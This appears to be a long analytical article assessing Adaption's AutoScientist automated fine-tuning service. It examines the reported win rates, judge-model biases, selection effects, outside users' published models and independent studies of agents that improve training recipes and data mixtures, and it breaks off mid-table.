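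Newer documentation shows that access to the tool has widened. The interface in API Evangelist's catalogue has eight operations, all for datasets. A programmer can use it to estimate the cost of reworking a dataset, for example, but not to start a training run. However, AI Engineer's list of company sources, last checked on 27 August 2026, includes an Adaption post titled "AutoScientist API: Automated Model Training".

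## How strong are the results Adaption reports?

Adaption's main evidence for AutoScientist is a comparison with its own research staff. In its May 2026 launch post, the company reported a win rate of 48% with settings the staff chose and 64% with settings AutoScientist chose. A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. But Adaption published few details of the test, and parts of the procedure may have favoured AutoScientist.

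### The launch experiment

The experiment covered eight subject areas and datasets of 5,000 to 100,000 examples. Adaption fine-tuned open-weight models available through Together AI and ran the evaluations itself. In the Product Hunt listing *Adaption AutoScientist*, Austin said the models covered nearly every open-weight architecture that Together AI offers for fine-tuning, including DeepSeek, Llama and Gemma. Hooker said that AutoScientist's advantage held across model sizes, and for both mixture-of-experts models and dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

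The win rate rose by 16 percentage points. In relative terms, the gain is:

(64 − 48) / 48 = 0.333, or 33%

Adaption gave the average gain as 35%, but a rise from 48% to 64% is a relative gain of 33%. The small difference has at least two innocent explanations. Adaption may have rounded the scores, since a rise from 47.6% to 64.4% is a 35% gain. Or it may have calculated the gain for each run and then taken the average. If one run rose from 41% to 60% and another from 55% to 68%, the average scores would be 48% and 64%, but the relative gains would be 46% and 24%, which average 35%.

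Win rates rose from 48% to 64%, so some press reports were wrong to say that AutoScientist had "more than doubled" them. Even the number of wins per loss rose by a factor of only 1.93, from 0.92 to 1.78. Amit Chowdhry's launch report for Pulse 2.0 gave the win rates correctly. Austin's claim that AutoScientist "outperforms human AI researchers by 35%" uses the right number but overstates the scope of the test. The staff and the software competed only at choosing training configurations, which is one part of a researcher's job.

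### What the 48% means

The two win rates add up to 112%, so unless there were ties, they can't come from a direct contest between the staff's models and AutoScientist's. Both were probably measured against the base model. Avinaash's page for a chart-reading model, for example, has a results column headed "Win rate vs. base model".

If the launch experiment used the same measure and had no ties, the staff's models won 48 out of 100 comparisons with the models they started from, so they were slightly worse on average. AutoScientist's lead over the unchanged base model would then be 14 points, smaller than its lead over the staff.

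A result below 50% is plausible because fine-tuning often goes wrong. In a comment on the Product Hunt listing, Austin wrote that most attempts fail, usually because of forgetting, overfitting or conflicting training signals. But an average that includes failures is a low standard. A team that tests its models would discard the bad ones and keep using the base model. If half the staff's models had a win rate of 58% and the other half 38%, the average would be 48%. Replacing the failures with the base model, at 50%, would raise it to 54%. AutoScientist's average could also rise this way if some of its runs failed, but calculating the increase would require the individual results.

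If Adaption counted only outright wins, the staff's 48% win rate could still mean that their models were better than their base models. For example, if 10% of the comparisons were ties, the staff's models won 48% and lost 42%.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of analysing paired comparisons, can be used to estimate how AutoScientist's models would have done directly against the staff's. In this model, each competitor has a strength, and the odds that one beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. The odds of beating the base were 64 to 36 for AutoScientist's models and 48 to 52 for the staff's. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 1.93, which means AutoScientist's models would beat the staff's in about 66% of comparisons. This estimate is rough because it treats the averages as if they came from one pair of models and one base.

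### Was the comparison fair?

AutoScientist could use results from earlier jobs and from its own previous attempts. Adaption did not say in the launch post whether its staff also had repeated attempts. If they chose one configuration per dataset and saw no results before the final test, AutoScientist could have outperformed them just by trying more often.

To see how much this could matter, suppose the staff and AutoScientist are equally good at proposing recipes, and the true win rates of their proposals follow a bell curve with an average of 48% and a standard deviation of 6 points. On average, a single attempt would then have a win rate of 48%, the best of five 55%, and the best of ten 57%. With these invented numbers, choosing the best of five attempts would account for 7 of the 16 points without any difference in skill.

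Users still benefit from repeated attempts, because they care about the final model, not how many recipes the software discarded. But to decide whether to buy AutoScientist, a company would need to compare it with an engineer who has the same number of training runs, or with a simple program that picks recipes at random from a sensible range. If random search reached 62% with the same number of runs, the company would have little reason to pay for anything more sophisticated.

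The staff may also have worked on models they did not know well. Hooker attributes part of AutoScientist's advantage to researchers having experience with only a few model families. If she is right, its lead should be largest on the families the staff had used least. An engineer who has spent a year fine-tuning Llama models would probably do better on Llama than a researcher who usually works with other models, so the engineer's company should expect a smaller gain than the average.

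Hooker's explanation could be tested against results for each model, but Adaption did not publish them. It also did not report how many comparisons it made, who or what judged them, how it treated ties, how much the results varied between runs, or how much the computing cost.

The number of comparisons is probably the least worrying omission. With 200 comparisons each for the staff's model and AutoScientist's, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.9 points, less than a third of a 16-point gap. The experiment also covered many models and datasets. With only 50 comparisons each, the standard error would be 9.8 points, so a 16-point gap in a single test would be weak evidence, but an average over many such tests would still be fairly precise.

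For someone with one dataset and one model, the variation between runs matters more than the average. An average gain of 16 points could mean that nearly every model gained between 12 and 20, or that half gained 32 and the rest gained nothing. According to Chowdhry, Adaption said the gains were consistent across the eight subject areas. That makes such a split between subjects less likely, but a subject's average can still hide large differences between models. In Adaption's later medical tests, Llama and Gemma models improved, but the original Qwen model came first more often than any of its fine-tuned versions.

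The cost matters because a search may train several models to produce one. If AutoScientist used ten times as much computing as the staff did, part of the gain came from the extra computing. Adaption covered that cost during the free period, but a paying customer might prefer a model with a 60% win rate at a fifth of the price.

The effect of the data is also hard to separate from that of the settings. If the staff's recipes ran on the original data and AutoScientist's on reworked data, the 16-point difference includes whatever the reworking added. If both used the same data, the experiment tested the choice of settings but not joint optimization. Testing all four combinations of original or reworked data and staff or AutoScientist settings would show the effect of changing the data, the settings, or both.

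*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes its human baseline more fully than Adaption does. The study compared AI agents with 28 experienced researchers on reducing faults such as deception in a language model. Each person had up to eight hours and worked towards the same benchmarks as the agents. The team then checked the agents' best methods on larger models and on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for. Adaption doesn't say how long its staff spent on each recipe, so readers can't judge whether they had enough time.

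### Stopping above 60%

In the evaluations Hooker presented, the win rates clustered above 60%. She explained that, to save computing, the system could stop once a model's win rate exceeded 60%, so the clustering did not show a limit on how good the models could become. She said the results improved further when Adaption removed the threshold. The launch figure of 64% is also just above the threshold, so the rule probably affected it too.

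The rule can make AutoScientist look weaker than it is, because a search that stops at 61% never finds the recipe that would have reached 70%. It can also make a model look better than it is, because a system that keeps testing until it gets a high score is more likely to stop on a lucky one.

Consider a search that never improves on the base model, so that every model it tests has a true win rate of 50%. It makes five checks, each with new and independent comparisons, and stops if a score exceeds 60%. If the chance of passing one check is p, the chance of passing at least once is:

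1 − (1 − p)⁵

With 50 comparisons per check, a model needs at least 31 wins to pass. A model at parity manages this 5.9% of the time, and five checks raise the chance to about 26%. Larger checks reduce the problem quickly:

| Comparisons per check | Wins needed | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31 | 5.9% | 26% |
| 100 | 61 | 1.8% | 8.5% |
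| 200 | 121 | 0.2% | 1% |

With 200 comparisons, a useless model would rarely pass, but a decent one could still get an inflated score. For example, a model with a true win rate of 58% passes a single 200-comparison check about 26% of the time, and at least one of five about 78% of the time. Whenever it passes, its recorded score is at least 60.5%, or at least 2.5 points above its true rate. The error is modest, but it is always upward, so averaging over many models does not remove it.

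The table applies to independent checks. If AutoScientist reuses the same prompts, a model that does well on them once will probably do so again, and the chance of a lucky pass is smaller than the table shows. But reuse also means the search can gradually adjust the data and settings to suit those particular prompts.

Testing on new prompts that played no part in the search removes this selection bias. A parity model that passed by luck would average 50% on the new prompts. Adaption describes the test data as held out on its model pages, but the search may still have used it. Some of the further gain that Hooker reported without the 60% rule could also be luck, because a longer search has more scores to choose from.

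Stopping early is not a problem if the reason for stopping is unrelated to how good the score is. *Optimal stopping*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, introduces a tool that stops an evaluation once the estimate is precise or stable enough. This saves computing without favoring high scores over low ones.

### What judge models reward

A fresh test set corrects for luck but not for a judge model's consistent biases. A judge that gives long answers higher scores will do the same on new prompts. AutoScientist is more exposed to this than a person who chooses a recipe once, because it uses the judge's verdicts to decide what to try next. Its search can't distinguish a real improvement from a change that raises the score for the wrong reason.

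Length is the best-known example. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four judge models to compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, even though the average difference between winner and loser was only 13 or 14 words. When the researchers held all summaries to about a tenth of the article's length, the longer one won only 57%. Some of the original preference may have been justified, since a longer summary can contain more facts, but the study had no human verdicts to check this against.

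*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested AI judges on pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, nearly three times as long. An unbiased judge should have declared a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter answer, at −0.12. Longer answers can therefore help or hurt a fine-tuned model's score, depending on the judge.

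Newer judges may have less of this bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including several released in 2026, on MT-Bench, a collection of answers with expert human verdicts. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was almost zero (below 0.011). Zarei and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 before they controlled the length. Both results can be right, because the tasks and judges were different. A judge can also have a correlation near zero if its preferences cancel out, for instance if it favours long answers to essay questions and short ones to factual questions.

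The study by Norman and colleagues includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose judgments had a correlation of only 0.0007 with length. Adaption's researchers used this model as the judge in their Invent a Dataset tests, and at least one AutoScientist user also reported results from it. If Adaption used the same model for the launch experiment, length alone probably explains little of the 16-point gap.

Formatting may be a bigger concern. Soumik also showed judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. The bias scores in favour of markdown were +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o, which was again the most neutral. Two human annotators looked at 30 of the pairs and preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the five judges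 chose markdown between 73% and 97% of the time, a much stronger preference than the annotators showed.

A small change in formatting could move a win rate by several points. Without ties, a score of +0.76 means that the judge picks the markdown version 88% of the time. Suppose a fine-tuned model is exactly as good as its base but adds headings and lists to a fifth of its answers where the base writes plain prose. On those prompts it wins 88% of comparisons, and on the rest it wins half:

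0.2 × 88% + 0.8 × 50% = 57.6%

The model would appear to have improved by 7.6 points. This could plausibly happen with AutoScientist, because many of Adaptive Data's rewritten prompts ask for answers under set headings. But the open-weight models that people fine-tune often use markdown already, which leaves less room for an artificial gain. The bias also affects the launch comparison only to the extent that AutoScientist's models used more formatting than the staff's.

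Judges also tend to favour their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, rated them more favourably than the others did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were mostly responding to the text.

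This preference can extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgments using models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. No judge rated its own answers. For each family's answers, the study compared support from a judge of the same family with support from the other judges. Counting only how often Qwen prefers Qwen would mix bias with quality, because Qwen's answers were the best in the group. Same-family support was higher in all four cases, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

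Familiarity may explain much of this effect. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict the words of same-family answers more easily, and accounting for this reduced the measured preference by 61%. But Zarei and colleagues tested a model that both wrote and judged summaries, and overall it did not favor its own summaries more than the other judges did.

Self-preference can bias a comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version, even though both belong to the same family, if the training data came from a model related to the judge. For example, if a Gemini model rewrote the training examples and another Gemini model judged the results, the fine-tuned model would have learned to write more like the judge, while the base model would not. Researchers call this problem preference leakage. Adaption could rule it out by using a judge unrelated to the model that rewrites the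 data.

The order of the two answers can also affect the verdict. Awuni and colleagues' judges chose the first answer about 78% of the time, and 55% of their verdicts switched to the other model when the researchers swapped the answers. If a tester always put the fine-tuned model first, a judge like this would give it a high win rate even if fine-tuning had not improved it. Randomising the order prevents this, but the bias still makes real differences look smaller. If position alone decided half the verdicts, a measured win rate of 64% would mean that the fine-tuned model won 78% of the remaining comparisons. Norman and colleagues found only a small position bias in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which chose the first answer at a rate 3.8 points away from 50%.

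Judging can be made more reliable at little cost. Soumik had AI judges reason step by step through a list of criteria, assess each pair in both orders, and declare a tie if the verdicts conflicted. This raised agreement with human verdicts by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though agreement still reached only 71%. With Flash, the method cost about a tenth of a cent per evaluation, so 1,000 comparisons would cost about a dollar.

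For specialised subjects, it is more important to check the results with experts. Zarei and colleagues cite Szymanski and colleagues (2025), who found that judge models agreed with experts only about two thirds of the time on tasks that required expert knowledge. For medical models, a few hundred blind comparisons by doctors of how the staff's models and AutoScientist's answered the same new questions would be much stronger evidence than another average from a judge model.

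## What have outside users found?

Outside users have had mixed results with AutoScientist. Eleven win rates from public model pages range from 38% to 79%. The pages don't list the number of comparisons behind the highest rates. They list it clearly for only two of the eleven, and neither of those shows an improvement over the base model.

### The AutoScientist Challenge

Several of these models were entries in the AutoScientist Challenge, which Adaption announced on 5 June 2026. Entrants had four weeks to compete for $50,000 in ten categories. They had to release their weights and data publicly, and entries were to be judged on held-out test sets. There appears to be no public list of the winners or their scores.

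Results from the judging would be easier to trust than the win rates on the model pages, which come from different prompts and base models. Under the release rule, anyone who doubts a win rate can still download the model and compare it with its base on new prompts.

Entrants defined success differently. pandeyankit84, who entered the "All Other Domains" category, assumed that the contest measured improvement by the dataset's quality grade. manifesta, who trained models to answer questions about scientific charts, published a win rate and the full training log. On the same page, which dates from August, manifesta describes the model as a submission to "AutoScientist Part 2", so there was probably a second round.

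### Published win rates

Where the number of comparisons is available, a standard formula gives a 95% range for the win rate:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the measured win rate as a fraction and n is the number of comparisons. If someone repeated the test many times with new prompts, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true win rate. The range accounts only for random error, so a judge model's biases could add more error.

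| Model | Training examples | Win rate | Comparisons | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avinaash, charts, from Llama 3.3 70B | 24,072 | 79% | not stated | – |
| huyxdang, finance, from Llama 3.3 70B | 48,127 | 74% | not stated | – |
| Avinaash, charts, from Llama 4 Scout | 30,769 | 72% | not stated | – |
| *Adaptive Math 2*, from Llama 4 Scout | 1,306 | 66% | not stated | – |
| Second mathematics model, from Llama 4 Scout | 1,348 | 58% | not stated | – |
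| Health questions, from Qwen3.5-0.8B | 789 | 56% | not stated | – |
| Crypto signals | 27,965 | 52.56% | not stated | – |
| manifesta, charts, from Qwen3.5-9B | 6,976 | 51% | 100 | 41–61% |
| manifesta, charts, from Gemma 3 27B | 17,070 | 50% | not stated | – |
| Medical reasoning, first run, from Qwen3.5-0.8B | 20,000 | 42% | 200 | 35–49% |
| Medical reasoning, second run, from Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60,000 | 38% | not stated | – |

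*Adaptive Math 2*'s 66% win rate is probably not just luck. With 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval would be 57% to 75%, and even 34 comparisons would be just enough to exclude 50%. The second mathematics model had the same base and slightly more examples, but won only 58% of its comparisons. If each test had 100 comparisons, chance could explain that 8-point difference.

It is less clear that the 66% model is better at mathematics. The two sample problems on its page are to solve 4x − 9 = 19 and to find the third angle of a triangle whose other angles are 45° and 65°. Llama 4 Scout can almost certainly do both without further training. If the test prompts were this easy, both models would usually have been right, and the judge's choice would have depended on their explanations. Clearer explanations are still useful for tutoring, which is one of the intended uses, but measuring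 mathematical ability requires counting correct answers on harder problems, which a program can do.

### The crypto-signal model

The crypto-signal model reads evidence about a cryptocurrency project, such as release notes or a code change, and returns a recommended action, a likely price direction and a confidence level. After five iterations, the best version won 52.56% of comparisons with its base model. Its author calls this a modest but real improvement.

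Whether it is real depends on the missing number of comparisons:

| Comparisons | 95% range for a win rate of 52.56% |
|---|---|
| 78 | 41.5–63.6% |
| 200 | 45.6–59.5% |
| 500 | 48.2–56.9% |
| 1,000 | 49.5–55.7% |
| 2,000 | 50.4–54.7% |

The table starts at 78 comparisons because, if every comparison had a winner, that is the smallest number that can produce 52.56% (41 wins out of 78). The range excludes 50% only with about 1,460 comparisons or more, which would be a much larger test than the 100 or 200 comparisons that other users reported.

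Choosing the best version weakens the evidence further. If five models were no better than the base and each had a separate test of 500 comparisons, the highest score would average about 52.6%, almost exactly what the author reported.

The training data may also have made the test too easy. The author started with 1,002 rows from a live database, containing about 272 different signals, and the platform expanded them to 27,965 rows, or roughly 100 per signal. If versions of the same signal were in both the training data and the test set, the model could have done well partly by remembering them. Preventing this would require keeping all the rows from each signal in either the training data or the test set.

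A judge model is also an odd choice for this task, because it compares how sensible the forecasts sound when they could be checked against what the market did. Some of the forecasts cover the next 24 hours, so a few months of signals would be enough for a proper test.

### A healthcare model that lost to its base

The developer of the medical reasoning model described a failed attempt in unusual detail. The developer started with a public dataset of medical questions and long, worked-out answers. Adaptive Data raised the dataset's grade from B to A and its overall score by 30%. The developer expected training on the improved data to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, better at medical reasoning.

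The first run used 20,000 examples and three epochs. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the adapted model with its base on 200 held-out prompts, and the adapted model lost 42% to 58%. The 95% range for its win rate is 35% to 49%, which narrowly excludes parity. A model exactly as good as its base would do this badly about 1.4% of the time. Across all medical tasks, the adapted model's win rate was slightly higher, at 46%. If that figure also came from 200 comparisons, its 95% range is 39% to 53%, so the two models could be tied.

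The loss figures show that the model learned its training examples but little that carried over to new ones. Training loss fell from 2.27 to 1.19, meaning that the average probability (geometric mean) the model gave the correct next token rose from about 10% to about 30%. Validation loss, measured on examples outside the training data, flattened after about one epoch. It fell only from 1.559 to 1.525, equivalent to a rise in probability from 21% to 22%.

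The author diagnosed overfitting, which is reasonable, but the validation loss had stopped improving rather than started to rise. By this measure, the later epochs were mostly wasted, not harmful. The judge also didn't rate the answers as better despite the small drop in validation loss, which can happen when the dataset's answers are not the kind the judge rates highly.

For the second run, the author used 60,000 examples and added general-purpose data to prevent catastrophic forgetting, as the platform advised. The run also used a higher peak learning rate and more weight updates. This time the adapted model lost 38 to 62.

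The author concluded that the second run was worse and blamed the learning rate and the extra updates. But the second run may not have been worse. If its test also had 200 comparisons, the 4-point drop is smaller than the standard error of the difference between the runs, which is about 4.9 points. The evidence that the changes failed to fix the problem is much stronger, since the range for the second run would be 31% to 45%. Because the data and several settings changed together, the two runs can't show which change helped or hurt.

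### Were the answers too long?

The author attributes this result to overly long training answers. They averaged about 780 words, so the model learned to be wordy, and the judge preferred the base model's more concise answers. The author called the effect structural, meaning that different settings or a different mix of data would not remove it.

Long answers could well be the cause, probably because the length made them worse. A model with 0.8 billion parameters has many chances to make a mistake or repeat itself in 780 words, and one wrong step can spoil the conclusion. The judge probably wasn't penalizing length itself, since Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts.

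The safety rules are another possible cause. The author designed the data to teach the model to hedge, recommend checking with a clinician, and refuse when uncertain. A judge may rate a direct answer higher even where a doctor would want the caution, so the model may have lost some comparisons because it was cautious as intended.

Two runs are too few to justify the word "structural." The health-questions model in the table, trained from the same base on only 789 examples, won 56% of its comparisons. The two results are not directly comparable, because its test prompts were different and the number of comparisons is missing. Still, its result is some evidence that fine-tuning can work on a model this small.

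The most direct test of the author's explanation would be to shorten the 20,000 training answers to about 150 words each, keep the questions and recipe the same, and train again. If length was the problem, the win rate should rise to around 50% or higher. The author would need about 600 comparisons for each model, three times as many as in the original test, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 42% to 50%.

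A cheaper test, requiring no training, would be to have another model shorten the adapted model's existing answers without correcting them. The judge could then compare the shortened answers with the base model's. If they still lost, their content was probably at fault. The author could also sort the lost comparisons by whether the adapted model had hedged or refused, which would show how much the safety rules affected the results. Many of the questions resemble exam questions, so counting correct final answers would show whether the model's medical knowledge had changed.

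### The chart models

manifesta completed three AutoScientist runs and reported on all of them, although only one produced weights for download. That model, based on Qwen3.5-9B, won 51 of 100 comparisons. The author described this as "no measurable win", which is correct. The second run, on Gemma 3 27B, ended in a 50–50 tie. The third, on mathematics and code, made the model worse.

In the third run, the length of the gradient peaked at 744.9, compared with 4.44 and 0.79 in the two chart runs. Gradient clipping would limit the size of the resulting step, but the step could still go in a bad direction. A spike like this often comes from faulty examples, so it would make sense to check the data first.

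The published chart model barely differs from its base. manifesta inspected the files and found added matrices in only 8 of the model's 32 layers, because the recipe placed them in a type of attention layer that Qwen3.5-9B uses only once in every four layers. The run trained 3.9 million parameters, equal to about 0.04% of the model's size. None were in the part that processes images, so the training could change how the model reasons about a chart but not how it processes the image.

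The author also thought the run was far too short, with 21 weight updates of one example each, but probably misread the log. The log records one epoch over 6,976 rows, and if the run covered them all, each update used about 330 examples. The same calculation gives about 360 examples per update for the first medical run. Training software often records the batch size per processor, which would explain the "1" in the log.

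In the table, all five models based on Llama won at least 58% of their comparisons, while the known results for Qwen and Gemma were between 38% and 56%. The small number of adapted layers may help explain this difference. The published Llama recipes adapt both the attention layers and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, while the Qwen recipes adapt only the attention layers. The Qwen3.5 models are also newer, so there may have been less room for improvement. Qwen had a similarly poor result in Adaption's own medical tests, although Gemma improved there. The tasks differ too much to separate these causes, but someone choosing a base model can't assume that a Llama result will carry over to Qwen.

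manifesta also found a practical problem. The exported adapter names a base model that does not exist on Hugging Face under that name, so standard software cannot load it automatically. The author worked out the right base by comparing 66 entries in two configuration files. The medical reasoning model's author had to change the name of the base model as well. This takes a minute for someone who knows what to change, but it could stop the less experienced users that AutoScientist is meant to help.

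### Why these models are not a fair sample

Users choose which models to publish, and a contest with prize money gives them a reason to submit only their best. Someone who tries five datasets and publishes the best result leaves no public record of the other four. The failed mathematics and code run is known only from manifesta's notes. The medical reasoning model is an exception because its author presented the failure as a finding, but few entrants are likely to do the same.

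Adaption's page template may also leave out results that are not wins. Six of the models in the table have pages that follow the template and include a table of win rates, all above 50%. Three other pages follow the template but have no such table. One of them, in *adaption_squad*, is by sudip-adaption, whose account name suggests someone at the company rather than an outside user. All three runs used a learning rate of 0.00001, a fifth or less of the rate in the six runs with results. Training at such a low rate may hardly change a model, which would leave its win rate near 50%. The tests may instead have failed to finish.

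Some entries do not test AutoScientist's training. *AutoScientist Competition*, by Rishidar, used data from Adaption's platform but reported a separate training method, QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a compressed copy of the model. The page gives the dataset an A but reports no win rate. A good result would be evidence for the data, not for the search that chooses recipes. *FinPath AutoScientist Model*, by doraking, did use AutoScientist to train a personal-finance model, but no evaluation was published.

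pandeyankit84's entry had no trained weights, but it did include a better test than a win rate. The test measures how often a model calls the right tool, refuses when no tool fits, or asks for missing information. It also includes tools that were not in the training data. A program can score all of this, so the result would not depend on a judge model's taste.

### Customer evidence

No customer appears to have published its own before-and-after test of AutoScientist. The AI Singapore figures came from Adaption and do not cover model quality. The public models do not provide that outside evidence either, since few people seem to use them. On the six user pages where Hugging Face displays a count, monthly downloads ranged from 7 to 95.

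A useful customer report could be simple. For instance, a hospital that used an adapted model to draft letters to patients could compare how often staff had to correct drafts from that model, the base model, and the best model it could rent.

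## Can AI agents do this research, according to independent studies?

AI agents can do much of the work that AutoScientist automates, according to studies by other organisations. Agents have improved training recipes and data mixtures by running long series of experiments without a person choosing what to try next. They have been less successful at inventing methods that work for many models. No study has tested whether searching for data and recipe together works better than searching for one and then the other.

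### Improving the recipe

An early example is autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent edits a training script, runs a five-minute experiment, and keeps the edit only if the score improves. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* (2026) reports that about 700 experiments over two days produced about 20 improvements to Karpathy's code for training small language models, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, adapted the program to train a model with 0.8 billion parameters for expanding search queries. After 37 experiments overnight, the new model scored 19% higher than his previous one, which was twice the size. Lütke's project is close to what AutoScientist offers, but neither case was a controlled study.

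Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, gave a similar loop to teams of agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent had a speciality, such as the model's architecture or the learning-rate schedule. The agents could rewrite the training code but not the code that measured the result. People set up the tasks and assigned the specialities, then did not choose, edit or repair any of the 1,197 main trials. All three tasks were to train a small model from scratch within strict limits:

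| Task | Measure | Start | End | Change | Trials | Improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf: predict text with a model that fits in 16 megabytes | bits per byte (lower is better) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | −0.81% | 900 | 36 |
| NanoChat-D12: pretrain a language model in a fixed time | CORE, a combined score on language tasks | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | +38.7% | 200 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96: train an image classifier to 96% accuracy | seconds | 26.36 | 25.15 | −4.59% | 97 | 4 |

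The gains differ so much mainly because the starting points did. In Parameter Golf, the agents started from a public leaderboard record that other people had already worked hard to improve. In NanoChat, they started from an unmodified public recipe. One agent replaced part of its code that ran slowly on the available hardware. Later trials used the saved time to train on more text, and the first of these produced more than half of the total gain. AutoScientist's gains should likewise be large over a poor recipe and small over a good one.

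Only 45 of the 1,197 trials, or just under 4%, set a new best score. Another 592 ran properly without an improvement, and the rest crashed, broke a limit or missed the required accuracy. Progress also slowed. In Parameter Golf, 16 of the first 200 trials were improvements, but only 20 of the next 700 were.

The researchers also tested what made the search work, running 200 Parameter Golf trials for each version. Agents that could read the results of earlier trials found 16 improvements. Agents that knew the current best score but lacked this history found three, with none in their last 125 trials. They repeatedly exceeded the time limit for evaluation, doing so in 61.5% of their trials, compared with 19% for the agents with the history. The difference between the versions is large, but its exact size is uncertain because each ran only once. This supports one part of AutoScientist's design,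 its use of what it learned from earlier attempts.

Ning and colleagues say that their loop suits problems where a program can check the result, but is less suited to subjective ones. AutoScientist relies on a judge model's preferences, which are a noisier form of feedback than a measured time.

*AutoAdapt* (Sinha, Bastos and colleagues, 2026) tested a Microsoft system that is closer to AutoScientist because it adapts existing language models to a user's task. The system decides between methods such as fine-tuning a model and having it look up documents, then picks a model and a range of values for each setting. Language-model agents propose and criticise these choices using notes from about 100,000 public descriptions of models and datasets. To find the exact settings, the system runs a few trials on a tenth of the data. A language model predicts how the results would change with each setting,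 and the system fits a surrogate model to the real and predicted results to choose what to try next.

AutoAdapt's accuracy was on average 25% higher, in relative terms, than that of earlier automated systems on ten tasks, including medical exams, legal questions and fault diagnosis in cloud services. Much of this lead probably came from choosing a better model or method. On eight tasks where every system had to use the same model and SFT, AutoAdapt's average lead works out to about 5% over the three earlier systems and about 6% over standard default settings. On one mathematics test, an earlier system scored 30.0% and AutoAdapt scored 27.8%.

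A 5% gain can still be worthwhile, since AutoAdapt added only about 15 minutes and $4 to a job. It also needed few attempts: on a medical test, accuracy rose sharply on the second trial, kept rising until the fifth, and then levelled off. The limit of five iterations in one published AutoScientist job may therefore be enough to find good settings. However, AutoAdapt generates no training data, so the study doesn't show how many attempts a search needs when the data can change too.

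### Improving the data

In August 2026 Hugging Face published an experiment in which an agent, Claude Opus 5, could change only the data. It had to find the best training mixture for a vision-language model, a model that answers questions about images, with about 2 billion parameters. The training data came mostly from FineVision, a collection of 24.2 million examples from 185 sources. The agent could filter examples, change the proportions of the sources, divide training into stages, repeat examples, import outside data and generate new questions. Hugging Face locked the training settings and the scoring code, and the system stopped if anyone changed them.

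Each experiment took about 38 hours on eight H100s, which are Nvidia processors for data centres. The agent tried 19 mixtures, and the best one averaged 62.8% on ten benchmarks, up from 58.8% for the baseline. The baseline was the whole of FineVision mixed together, the best mixture that the company's researchers had found in more than 200,000 H100-hours of work. The agent had a budget of 11,000 H100-hours, but comparing the two totals doesn't show how much more efficient it was, because the researchers' hours also went into building the collection that the agent used.

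The main weakness of the experiment is that Hugging Face did not repeat runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. Two runs on the same mixture with different seeds would end with different scores, but Hugging Face did not directly measure how different. As indirect evidence, the agent found that on four benchmarks, the score of a single run varied between checkpoints (saved versions of the model) about as much as scores differed across seven mixtures.

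*A real run, a narrow result* (2026), an unsigned critique, finds that averaging the last three checkpoints lowers the gain from 4.0 points to about 3.3. It also notes that all 19 mixtures beat the baseline and even the worst scored 59.8%. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement. But all 19 comparisons use the same baseline run, so if that run scored one point low by chance, every gain is one point too large.

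It is much less certain which mixture was best. The fifth was best by the company's measure, but the eleventh was best by the agent's, which averages several checkpoints. Hugging Face also reported the result on the same ten benchmarks that the agent used to choose its experiments, with no final test on new ones.

A scoring error also misled the agent for three days. The grader for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, marked correct answers wrong if a blank line and an explanation followed the answer letter. The agent tried to fix the low scores by changing the training data, then read the grading code and found the error. With the grader corrected, the fifth mixture went from 4.6 points below the baseline on this test to 1.6 points above it. An AutoScientist user who sees only a win rate would be unlikely to notice a similar error.

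The experiment did not test the most distinctive part of Adaptive Data, because the agent never trained on examples it had generated. It calculated that a day of generation on eight processors would yield about 57,000 images with questions, or 0.6% of the 9.65 million examples in a typical mixture. The fine-tuning datasets in Adaption's launch experiment had only 5,000 to 100,000 examples each, so the system could rewrite all of them. Generated data therefore matters much more for AutoScientist, whether it helps or harms the results.

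### Running the whole cycle

In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the full job of preparing data, choosing a recipe, training, testing and trying again. They used PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours and one processor to improve a small model on a single benchmark, such as mathematics problems or health questions. The models had 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and had only been pretrained.

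The researchers gave the agent AutoTrainHub, a set of tools and written instructions based on the experience of human engineers. The instructions require the agent to check the format of its data, make a small trial run before a large one, examine a sample of answers after each test, and log every attempt. The table gives weighted averages over seven benchmarks:

| Models | Score |
|---|---|
| Before the agent's training | 7.53 |
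| Trained by a GPT-5.4 agent without AutoTrainHub | 23.21 |
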